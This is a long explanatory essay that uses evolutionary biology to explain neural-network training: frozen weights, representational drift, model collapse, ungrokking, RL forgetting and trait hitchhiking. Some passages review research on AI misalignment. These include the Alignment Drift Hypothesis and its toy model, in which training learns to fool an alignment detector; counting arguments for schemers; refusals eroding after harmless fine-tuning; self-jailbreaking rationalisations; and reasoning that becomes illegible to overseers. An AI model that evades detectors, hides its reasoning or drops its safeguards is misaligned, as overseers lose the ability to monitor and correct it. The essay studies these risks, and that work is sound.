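In nature, unused traits such as the eyes of cavefish decay partly because mutations occur in genes whether or not they matter. In gradient descent, by contrast, a parameter that has no effect on the loss for any training example has a gradient of zero, and without weight decay it keeps its initial value. An error that depends only on such parameters therefore doesn't accumulate damage. But random change does occur elsewhere in training, and it closely resembles genetic drift when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

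### Parameters that never move

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out exactly how a simple linear network learns over time. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, and with noise-free data, the distance from the correct value after time t is

d(t) = d(0) · e^(−λt/τ)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If λ is zero, the distance never changes. Advani and Saxe call the directions with zero curvature a frozen subspace. A network of this kind with 1,000 weights and 600 training examples has at least 400 of them. Directions with slight curvature do move, but under plain gradient descent a hundredth of the curvature means a hundred times the wait.

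The earlier model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from inputs that are always equal has one frozen direction. Every example changes both weights by the same amount, so training can change their sum but not their difference. If the correct sum is 2, weights that start at (4, −4) end at (5, −3), and weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1). These are the two solutions that gave different predictions when the inputs differed. The randomness in the error comes entirely from the starting values.

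Weight decay gradually removes the difference, so both runs end near (1, 1). *Minnorm training* (2018) reports a similar effect from a method that looks for the smallest weights that fit the data. Whatever the size of their initial weights, its networks eventually performed as well as a linear model from which the researchers had removed the frozen weights by hand. This helps when small weights are a good guess. If the true rule used only x₁, with weights of (2, 0), decay would lead every run to the same wrong answer.

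In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a training method that is a closer counterpart to biological mutation. The method adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. It keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep a harmful change. They proved that, for very small changes, this method is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise of equal strength on every weight.

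The noise moves even weights that have no effect on the loss. With random changes of about 0.001 per step, such a weight would typically wander 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 in a million steps, while gradient descent would not move it at all. Averaged over many runs, the two methods change the weights in the same way, so they differ in how far apart separate runs end up.

### Random movement among equally good solutions

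Gradient noise in ordinary training can move groups of useful weights together in ways that leave the loss unchanged, but it can't move a weight whose gradient is zero in every batch.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. One set of weights, U, turns the input x into hidden-layer activity, and another set, W, turns that activity into the output WUx. Rotating the hidden activity and adjusting W to compensate changes neither the outputs nor the loss, so the network has a continuous range of equally good solutions.

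Training continues after the network reaches this range. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting any example perfectly, so each new example pushes the weights slightly off the range. The gradient then pulls them back to a slightly different point on it. Nothing corrects these small shifts along the range, so they add up to a random walk.

For n-dimensional random inputs, the rate at which one hidden representation rotates towards another is

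D = η³γ⁴(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ)

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of weight decay. After t updates, the average squared angle is 2Dt. Halving the learning rate makes the movement per update eight times slower. With ten input dimensions, a learning rate of 0.005 and a γ of 0.04, the representation of one input would need about 200 billion updates to turn by a typical angle of one radian. The movement was much faster at the higher settings that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used to illustrate it.

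Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also varied how often one input appeared. When it appeared more often than the others, its representation drifted more slowly, and the theory closely matched their simulations. In a network with many input dimensions, an input that makes up half of all examples drifts at a little under half the rate of the rest. This resembles the weaker pressure on rare facts, except that here the answers stay correct while the internal representation moves. They expect similar results in nonlinear networks but left those to future work.

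Drift that preserves every trained answer can still change an untrained one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of equally good solutions for two-layer linear networks. The weights that handle input directions absent from the data can take any value, unless the total size of the weights must also be as small as possible.

For example, suppose that a network has trained on inputs A and C but not B, and that A activates one of two hidden units while B and C activate the other. The network then treats B as C. If the representations of A and C slowly rotate by 90 degrees and the output weights follow, the answers to A and C stay the same. But the weights from B have zero gradient, so they stay fixed. B now activates the unit that represents A, so the network treats B as A. Even though the weights specific to the error stay fixed, the error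 changes because the rest of the network changes.

In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, weight decay would erase the weights from B long before the rotation finished, so this effect would need a stronger source of noise. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, identified another source, the parts of the data that a network has learned to ignore. In one simple network, an example causes this kind of movement only if it contains both something relevant to the task and something irrelevant. The relevant representations drifted faster when the irrelevant part varied more or had more dimensions. This pattern held in four kinds of network with different learning rules, all far simpler than a language model.

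### Noise that favours flat solutions

The random walk has no preferred direction when all the solutions are equally flat. The two-parameter model of Yang and colleagues shows why noise favours the flatter ones when they differ. It describes a valley whose floor has zero loss everywhere but whose walls are steeper in some places:

L(x, y) = ½λ(x)y²

Here x is the position along the floor, y is the distance from it, and λ(x) is the steepness of the walls. The gradient is zero on the floor, but noise keeps knocking the network a little way up the walls, where the gradient includes a push of −½λ′(x)y² along the valley. On either side of the floor, this push is towards less steep walls. With enough noise, the network can even settle at a flat point where the loss is slightly above its minimum.

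In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this movement in a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. They saved the network at many points in training and continued training from each one using the whole dataset at every step, which removed the noise from random batches. Each continuation went straight to the bottom of the valley it was already in.

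Continuations from later points reached flatter valleys with a lower loss on test images, until a point called freezing. Continuations started after freezing all misclassified nearly the same images, which indicates that the network had stopped moving between valleys. Freezing usually happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make the noise stronger, delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions. Accuracy on test images varied only slightly.

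Genetic drift has no such stopping point, since mutation and chance continue as long as a population survives. In this small network, training settled early on one of the distinct solutions, and the choice wasn't purely random. But the preference for flat solutions doesn't necessarily favour the right one. In the BERT experiments, sharpness poorly predicted which grammatical rule a run had learned.

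### Models trained on other models' output

Drift in the biological sense occurs when each model learns from a sample of the previous model's output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that the simplest version of this process is mathematically identical to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift. The sample size corresponds to the population size.

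If an item makes up a share p of the text and the sample contains M items, the chance that it is missing from the sample is

(1 − p)^M

An item with a 0.1 percent share has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. Its expected share doesn't change, because it sometimes appears twice or more. But once the item is lost, a model that only copies frequencies can't bring it back. After ten rounds of sampling, the chance of loss is about 84 percent. With a sample of 10,000, the chance of losing the item in the first round is about 0.005 percent.

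Sampling removes rare falsehoods as readily as rare truths. If a tenth of the statements on a subject repeat a misconception and the rest are correct, the misconception has a 10 percent chance of eventually becoming the only version left. Sampling can also remove the last mention of a fact from the training text, and the next model then incurs no loss for not knowing it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. Models first lose rare content, and later their output narrows until it has little in common with the original data. The researchers tested this in a language model by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the fine-tuned model write a continuation for every passage in the training set, trained the next model on those continuations,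 and continued this way for nine generations.

They measured each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, on real articles. The model trained on real articles scored 34, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original data. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also received a random 10 percent of it.

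This experiment combined neutral drift with a bias against rare wording, because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations. That bias operates even in a very large sample. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, separated the two effects by sampling words at their predicted frequencies. The main experiments used trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation received 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Le then counted how many of the original sample's rarer words remained in the training text after 12 generations.

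| Training text for each new generation | Rare words kept, Darwin | Rare words kept, Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 87% |
| All text from earlier generations | 100% | 100% |

A calculation of pure drift from word frequencies, with no fitting, predicted every final figure in the first four rows to within a percentage point. Fresh text restores lost words, much as migrants bring lost genes back into a population. On Darwin, the 10 percent of fresh text contained only 15 percent of the rare words, but the chain kept 49 percent because copying preserved many words between arrivals of fresh text.

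Neural networks follow the drift calculation less closely. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, starting each generation from the original pretrained weights. After ten generations without fresh text, the model kept 59 percent of the rare words, compared with the 33 percent expected from pure drift. The pretrained weights probably resupplied words that had vanished from the training text. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) also found that networks trained on sequences collapse more slowly than expected from drift. These networks assign some probability to items they have never seen, which slows the loss of variety but also lets spurious items persist.

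Passing weights from one model to the next can also preserve errors. In another of Le's experiments, models learned 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights remembered more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

How much original data a chain needs depends on the type of model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that generate data by gradually removing noise. Their output became increasingly dispersed with 10 percent fresh data but stayed stable with 90 percent. Keeping all earlier data is safer than replacing it, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites 2025 work by Barzilai and Shamir in which keeping it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

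Selection can easily outweigh drift in these chains. When Le kept only the half of the generated text that was most probable under a model of human writing, the Darwin chain retained 2 percent of its rare words, compared with 20 percent with a random half. A filter that favoured rare words retained 56 percent, but the models became worse at predicting human text. Riis shows in theory that filtering for quality or correctness can preserve structure that plain copying would lose. How developers choose the text that each model passes on therefore heavily affects what happens to an error in the chain.

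### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A model might also lose good dispositions as developers repeatedly modify it. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a strong version of this idea that they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an AI that starts with the values its developers intended will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers keep selecting for alignment with a fixed but unreliable test. The modifications could be further training or the growth of a long-term memory.

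One argument for the hypothesis is that alignment, like the heat in a warm pot, is a specific arrangement, and random changes tend to destroy specific arrangements. But Clymer and colleagues point out that developers would notice most kinds of misalignment and correct them. A drifting model would have to become misaligned while still passing their tests, and this covert misalignment is a specific arrangement too. The hypothesis therefore needs some reason why models would drift into covert misalignment more readily than out of it.

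A counting argument could provide the reason. In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, it makes three claims about parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a model's parameters:

- Covertly misaligned models with a competitive loss occupy a much larger region than aligned ones.
- Paths of low loss connect the aligned and misaligned regions, so the gradient doesn't keep a model in one of them.
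- After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

They knew of no experiments that had tested these claims.

### Goals and parameter settings

The claim about size rests on the large number of goals that would give a model a reason to appear aligned, as does the argument for expecting schemers. Critics object that counting goals isn't the same as counting parameter settings.

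A network that draws pictures on request could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. Networks that do this occupy far less of parameter space than networks that don't, even though there are countless possible llamas and only one way to draw none. This is because drawing and deleting a llama requires machinery, which fixes parameters that could otherwise take almost any value. Counting possible llamas would therefore greatly overestimate how many networks draw one.

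The same could be true of hidden goals. Suppose the machinery for one hidden goal requires each of 100 parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range. Networks with that machinery then occupy 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space available when those parameters are free. Networks with hidden goals would have to occupy 10¹⁰⁰ separate regions of that size to fill the same amount of space.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that a hidden goal, unlike the llama, may help a model score well in training. It can be difficult to work out which behaviour scores well. A model with a long-term goal could derive that behaviour by reasoning that a high score will help it reach the goal. This might take less machinery than storing a detailed description of everything that training rewards.

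The critics respond that a model can score well without reasoning about its training at all. They also doubt that training pushes the loss so low that only models with such reasoning could remain, since developers often stop early to save computation. Defenders agree that an aligned model needn't try to do well in training to succeed. The two sides still disagree about which solution a network can learn most easily, and counting goals does little to settle that unless the count includes the parameters needed to pursue them.

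Even an accurate measure of size would give the right probabilities only if training reached regions in proportion to their size. The preference for flat solutions gives this some support, because a flatter valley contains more settings with a low loss. But in the digit network, movement between valleys stopped early, and barriers separated BERT models that had learned different rules. Frozen parameters never change from their initial values. These results from small networks count against the claim that the starting point eventually stops mattering, although repeated changes to a model's data or memory could let it move between regions that ordinary training keeps separate.

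### How quickly alignment could drift

Clymer and colleagues estimated the speed of drift by simulating 10,000 agents, all aligned at first. At every step, each agent had a fixed probability of becoming misaligned, either detectably or undetectably. The simulation replaced detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose characteristics it sampled from the current population.

The share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly tend to become misaligned early, and removing the detectable ones leaves a population that drifts more slowly. After 100 steps, most of the remaining aligned agents take more than 100 steps to drift, and after 1,000 steps most take more than 1,000. The aligned share therefore falls by about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

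The absolute speed depended on the initial population. When many agents had drift probabilities near zero, the decline soon slowed. With fewer such agents, much more undetectable misalignment built up before it slowed. The simulation can't show whether drift favours misalignment, because it assumes this. In the simulation, an undetectably misaligned agent never changes back and is never removed.

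Gradient descent could produce a similar decline without random mutation. Clymer and colleagues built a second model with only four parameters, including one for alignment and one for the bias of a detector that measured it. Training rewarded a high reading from the detector and occasionally pushed alignment down slightly. Whenever the detector registered a problem, the gradient raised alignment but also made the detector more likely to overestimate alignment. Over time, alignment could fall further without affecting the loss. A large enough penalty for detector bias stopped the decline. In a real network, such a penalty might arise if fooling the detector damaged representations the model needed for other tasks.

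Based on evidence from real models, Clymer and colleagues judged the hypothesis probably false for the language-model agents of the time, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, so drift should have been easy to find in it, but its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. The misalignment they had seen in other models usually resembled characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded. In support of the hypothesis, they cited findings that harmless fine-tuning can remove safety training and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. They left open whether the hypothesis will describe more powerful systems better.

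Their own small experiment was inconclusive. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor punished misalignment, then gave it dilemmas in which it could protect itself by breaking the law or misleading people. Its behaviour changed little. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which we would not expect from steady drift.

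## Loss of trained behaviour that later training does not test

A model can also lose a behaviour it learned well if later training does not test it. In nature, an unused trait tends to disappear quickly when it reduces fitness or when its genes have another effect that selection favours. Weight decay resembles the first case, because it continually penalises any behaviour that needs large parameters. Interference resembles the second, because training on one behaviour can damage another by changing parameters that both use.

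### A general rule replaced by a memorised table

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attributed grokking, a network's delayed switch from memorising to a general rule, to the rule needing smaller weights to produce equally confident outputs. They predicted that the switch could also reverse, which they call ungrokking.

Their main task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. There are 12,769 such problems. A network can solve the ones in its training data with a general rule or with a memorised table. Either way, it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way, so the total loss is

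L = L(prediction) + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of weight decay. Training therefore favours whichever solution gives confident answers with smaller parameters.

The number of training examples determines which solution needs less total squared parameter size, because a table has to grow with every new example and a rule doesn't. Suppose that, to reach a given confidence, the rule needs 100 units of squared parameter size and the table needs a tenth of a unit per problem. With 10,000 problems the table needs 1,000 units, so the rule needs less. With 500 problems the table needs only 50 units, so the table needs less. The two need the same amount at 1,000 problems, which is the critical dataset size in this example.

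Varma and colleagues checked this assumption on networks that used only one kind of solution. They trained some on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and others on so many problems that the rule produced nearly all the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, while the others did not.

If a network has learned the rule and training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size, the rule still gets every remaining example right, so there are no prediction errors to push the network away from it. But a table would also get them right, with smaller parameters. Training should gradually strengthen the table and weaken the rule until the network fails on problems outside the smaller dataset.

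Networks often forget old skills when their training data change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues made three predictions that distinguish ungrokking from the ordinary kind:

- The loss of accuracy should be sudden, with a sharp boundary near the critical dataset size.
- Removing examples should be enough to cause it, whereas ordinary forgetting typically involves training on new ones.
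- The final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Doubling α doubles the cost of both solutions, so the size at which they cost the same stays where it was.

To test these predictions, they trained networks on the full dataset until accuracy on test problems reached 100 percent, then continued training on subsets of various sizes. Below a certain subset size, final test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero, even though the networks had seen no new examples. The curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly for different strengths of weight decay. The same pattern appeared in many other tasks.

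According to the theory, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size can end up with a mixture of rule and table. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 problems, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with middling accuracy, including one that solved 83 percent of the test problems.

The theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias towards efficient solutions. They also point out that modular addition is unusual in having two clearly separate kinds of solution. A language model combines many partial solutions that differ in efficiency, so reducing its data might not cause such a sudden loss.

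Ungrokking fits the biological prediction that traits disappear if they take resources to maintain. Animals in dark caves lose their eyes after the eyes stop being useful, but the network lost a rule that still solved every training problem. It lost the rule because a more efficient solution did equally well on the problems that remained.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and other organisations then fine-tune those models for their own purposes, often on data with no harmful requests. After only a few dozen updates, a model may answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. This is the best-known case of language models losing trained behaviour that later training does not test, and weight decay is too slow to explain it. At the rate in the first section's example, 30 updates would shrink an unused parameter by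 about a tenth of a percent.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this in two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions and answers, then tested it on harmful requests and on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent. In some runs, training could change every parameter. Others used LoRA, a common method that confines the changes to a few directions.

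| Model | Fine-tuning | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100 examples | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,000 examples | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 45% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 7% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100 examples | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,000 examples | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9% | 72% |

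Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. It reduced the rate of unsafe answers to zero, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to between 60 and 86 percent.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that refusals deteriorated much more than other skills. The LoRA run on Llama shows this most clearly, because the model lost only about 3 points of general knowledge while unsafe answers rose from 6 to 45 percent. The unrestricted runs on Llama are weaker evidence, because 5,000 examples also reduced its general knowledge almost to the level of guessing. On Qwen, LoRA hardly affected refusals. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the model and on how freely its parameters can change.

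### Competing explanations for the loss of refusals

One explanation for the loss of refusal is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push parameters against the directions that support refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the original Llama on the examples that conflicted least, according to one measure. The model still gave unsafe answers to 53 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76 percent when the examples were chosen at random. Conflict seems to make the loss of refusal worse, but the loss can be large even when there is little conflict.

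Guo and colleagues instead propose that the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning, which disrupts the process that triggers it. A pretrained model already represents harmful content, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. To test this, the researchers converted Llama's internal activity at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin an answer. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but the answer scores rose earlier and ended higher.

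They also copied the activity after the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage lies, because activity at that point almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would restore the refusal even if the damage were in an earlier layer.

How easily refusals can be restored is a better test of whether the ability survives. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. This suggests that much of the original mechanism was intact, although a model that had begun to refuse everything would also give no unsafe answers. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, without any change to the parameters. In the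 two Llama models with extra safety training, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 86 to 35 percent and from 60 to 2 percent. But an apology probably makes a refusal more likely after any request, even a harmless one.

*Self-Jailbreaking* describes a related failure in reasoning models after harmless training on mathematics or code. When given a harmful request, these models assumed in their written reasoning that the user had an innocent purpose the request had not mentioned, such as testing defences as a security professional, and then complied. This suggests that they still represented the request as needing a justification.

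Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, emphasise how far a model's parameters move in total. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and took the change in its parameters as a "danger" direction. Then they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured how far it moved in that direction. The parameters moved quickly at first, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score fell below 1. The model's refusals seem to have withstood a certain amount of change before they failed.

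This account is compatible with a disrupted route, because enough movement could disrupt it. The direction is plausibly shared because harmful and harmless fine-tuning both train a model to answer whatever it is asked, so they should change some parameters in the same way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest damage from ordinary harmless data in *Safety Offset Learning*, and they similarly argue that a learned shift from refusing to answering can carry over to harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues counted the loss of refusals as support for the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, but steady movement in one direction is unlike random drift.

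Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, dispute the idea that the internal basis of refusal survives fine-tuning. They identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that produce refusals. During fine-tuning, activity on harmful requests moved away from these directions, and the directions rotated. However, their main measurements come from fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, which directly rewards compliance and may do a different kind of damage from training that does not test refusal. Their method of penalising changes along the refusal directions kept refusals close to their original level while the models learned new tasks about as well as usual, so learning those tasks did not require damaging refusal.

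Fine-tuning on harmless data includes no harmful requests, so refusal goes unexpressed during this training. In nature, an unexpressed trait should decay only as fast as mutations damage it. Refusal disappears much faster because training directly changes parameters used for both refusal and ordinary answering. A closer biological parallel is the Mexican cavefish, in which eye loss is linked to extra taste buds.

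Ground squirrels in places with few snakes still recognised snakes after their organised defence had partly broken down. If Guo and colleagues are right, something similar also happens in AI models. A model may keep its ability to recognise harmful content because it uses the same knowledge to understand ordinary text.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.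 They also found a similar difference in a robot-control model.

The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers to the new task had changed. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts x:

KL(π₀‖π) = E over y from π₀ of [log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigns to answer y, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability. If the original model assigned an answer a probability of 50 percent and the fine-tuned model assigns it 5 percent, that answer contributes 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 nats. The calculation needs no data from the older tasks.

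The closest study of the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained further on only the digits, where it had to indicate whether each one was even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in the language models. Lambert quotes only the higher figure. In the small network, measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34 and 58 percent, so a large change in the parameters doesn't always cause much forgetting.

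The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning changes a model's answers less than supervised training. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns 60 percent probability to the label "4", 20 percent to "8" and 20 percent to odd labels. If reinforcement learning rewards every even label and only removes the odd ones, the probabilities become 75 percent for "4" and 25 percent for "8". A supervised dataset might instead label every even picture "0". Answering "0" would also earn a perfect score, but the network would have to learn an answer it almost never gave before.

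Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the successful answers and rescaling their probabilities gives the distribution closest to the original among those that always succeed. They measure closeness by KL(q‖p), where p is the original distribution and q is the new one, whereas the reverse, KL(p‖q), best predicted forgetting. Under certain conditions, repeated reinforcement learning also ends at the closest successful policy.

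Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could have caused the result. It trains on the model's own answers, and it usually makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science task. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that trained the model to avoid another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the digit task, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the original network's answers.

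Nobody yet knows why changing a model's answers to a new task damages its old skills, or whether the same relationship holds in the largest models. The older tasks in this experiment covered knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions, but not refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would protect refusals. A method that stays close to the original model should also tend to preserve its misconceptions and bad dispositions, unless they reduce the reward on the new task.

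### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A model's written reasoning, unlike its refusals, appears throughout reinforcement learning, but the reward often checks only the final answer. The computer scientist William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees such reasoning is meaningful. In a 2024 experiment, Merrill and other researchers found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Quanta also describes a model that learned only from correct reasoning but sometimes wrote invalid reasoning before a correct answer.

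The best-known case of unreadable reasoning is o3, the OpenAI model from the experiments on reward-seeking. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes it writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Later OpenAI models have sometimes mixed languages. In a test quoted in the same discussion, 0.55 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

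Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes a milder change, in which the model's reasoning is somewhat denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage about these models that also mentions illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few reinforcement learning environments.

These reports describe more than one problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that some researchers define legibility by whether a person can follow the reasoning, and others by whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. Reasoning written in clear sentences can still leave out a step that only a stronger model could fill in. An expert may be able to read technical jargon, but a string of repeated words may mean nothing to anyone.

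One explanation for o3's strange language is drift. If the reward doesn't depend on ordinary English, small changes in wording can accumulate during training. Another is compression, since developers often penalise long reasoning and a private shorthand would save tokens. But repeating the same word several times saves no tokens, and *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* reports a small experiment that also counts against compression.

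One researcher in the discussion of o3 argues for a third explanation, that the repeated words came mostly from later safety training, which trained the model directly on written reasoning. Before this stage, the reasoning had little repetition, but some words had already acquired new meanings. If this is right, reinforcement learning gave some words new meanings, and a later attempt to shape the reasoning directly made it less readable.

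Models can also inherit a reasoning style from earlier models. Participants in the discussion suspect that OpenAI prepared some GPT-5 models by training them on o3's reasoning, which would pass on o3's odd words even if they had never been useful. Anthropic's models may have inherited a readable style in the same way. One participant said that the company trained reasoning directly until Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from earlier models' reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

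Most other developers' models produce reasoning that is easier to read than o3's. One participant lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families as much closer to ordinary English, though some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Greater ability therefore doesn't necessarily lead to strange language. Critics reply that these developers may also have trained the reasoning to be readable, which would hide the effect of reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek is known to have done this after an early model mixed languages. Outsiders rarely know enough about how the other models were trained to settle the question.

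Experiments on small models allow more control. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined puzzle-solving models with 20 and 50 million parameters and found that their reasoning improved during reinforcement learning. The models considered more alternative moves but looked hardly any further ahead. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning worse, but a model reasoning about puzzle moves has less room to change its language than one reasoning in ordinary prose.

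The biological predictions suggest treating the content of the reasoning separately from its language. The results of Yu and colleagues suggested that the reward indirectly maintains a calculation in the reasoning if the correct answer depends on it. The reward maintains ordinary English only to the extent that the model reasons better in English. Pretraining gives models a strong tendency to reason in human language, and the results of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning will change this tendency slowly when readable reasoning already earns high rewards.

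Making reasoning readable may still reduce performance slightly. When DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language, performance fell. A trait that reduces performance should decline once nothing maintains it, so a reward based only on correct answers could slowly favour mixed languages even without random drift. The drop was small, however, and the experiment tested only language consistency, which is one part of what makes reasoning readable.

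## Traits that spread because they accompany rewarded behaviour

Training that ignores a trait can also make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. In a language model, a hitchhiking trait is one the reward doesn't target, but which becomes more or less common because it is correlated with rewarded outputs.

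### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation for a model in training. They give each output a score s for the trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω, which is 1.3 for an output that becomes 30 percent more probable. The step may also change the score of an output by Δs. The average score T then changes by

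ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

where E is an average over the outputs of the model before the step. Probabilities sum to one both before and after the step, so ω must average exactly 1. This means that E[ωs] − E[s] equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the definition of a covariance, and the equation becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with how much training reweights each output, plus any change in the trait itself. The second term is zero for a property of the text, because the update doesn't change whether a given sentence is flattering, for example.

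Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answers are cheerful, and that a training step multiplies the probability of cheerful answers by 1.3 on average and the probability of other answers by 0.8. The cheerful share rises to 0.4 × 1.3 = 52 percent. The covariance between cheerfulness and the multiplier is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, which accounts for the whole increase.

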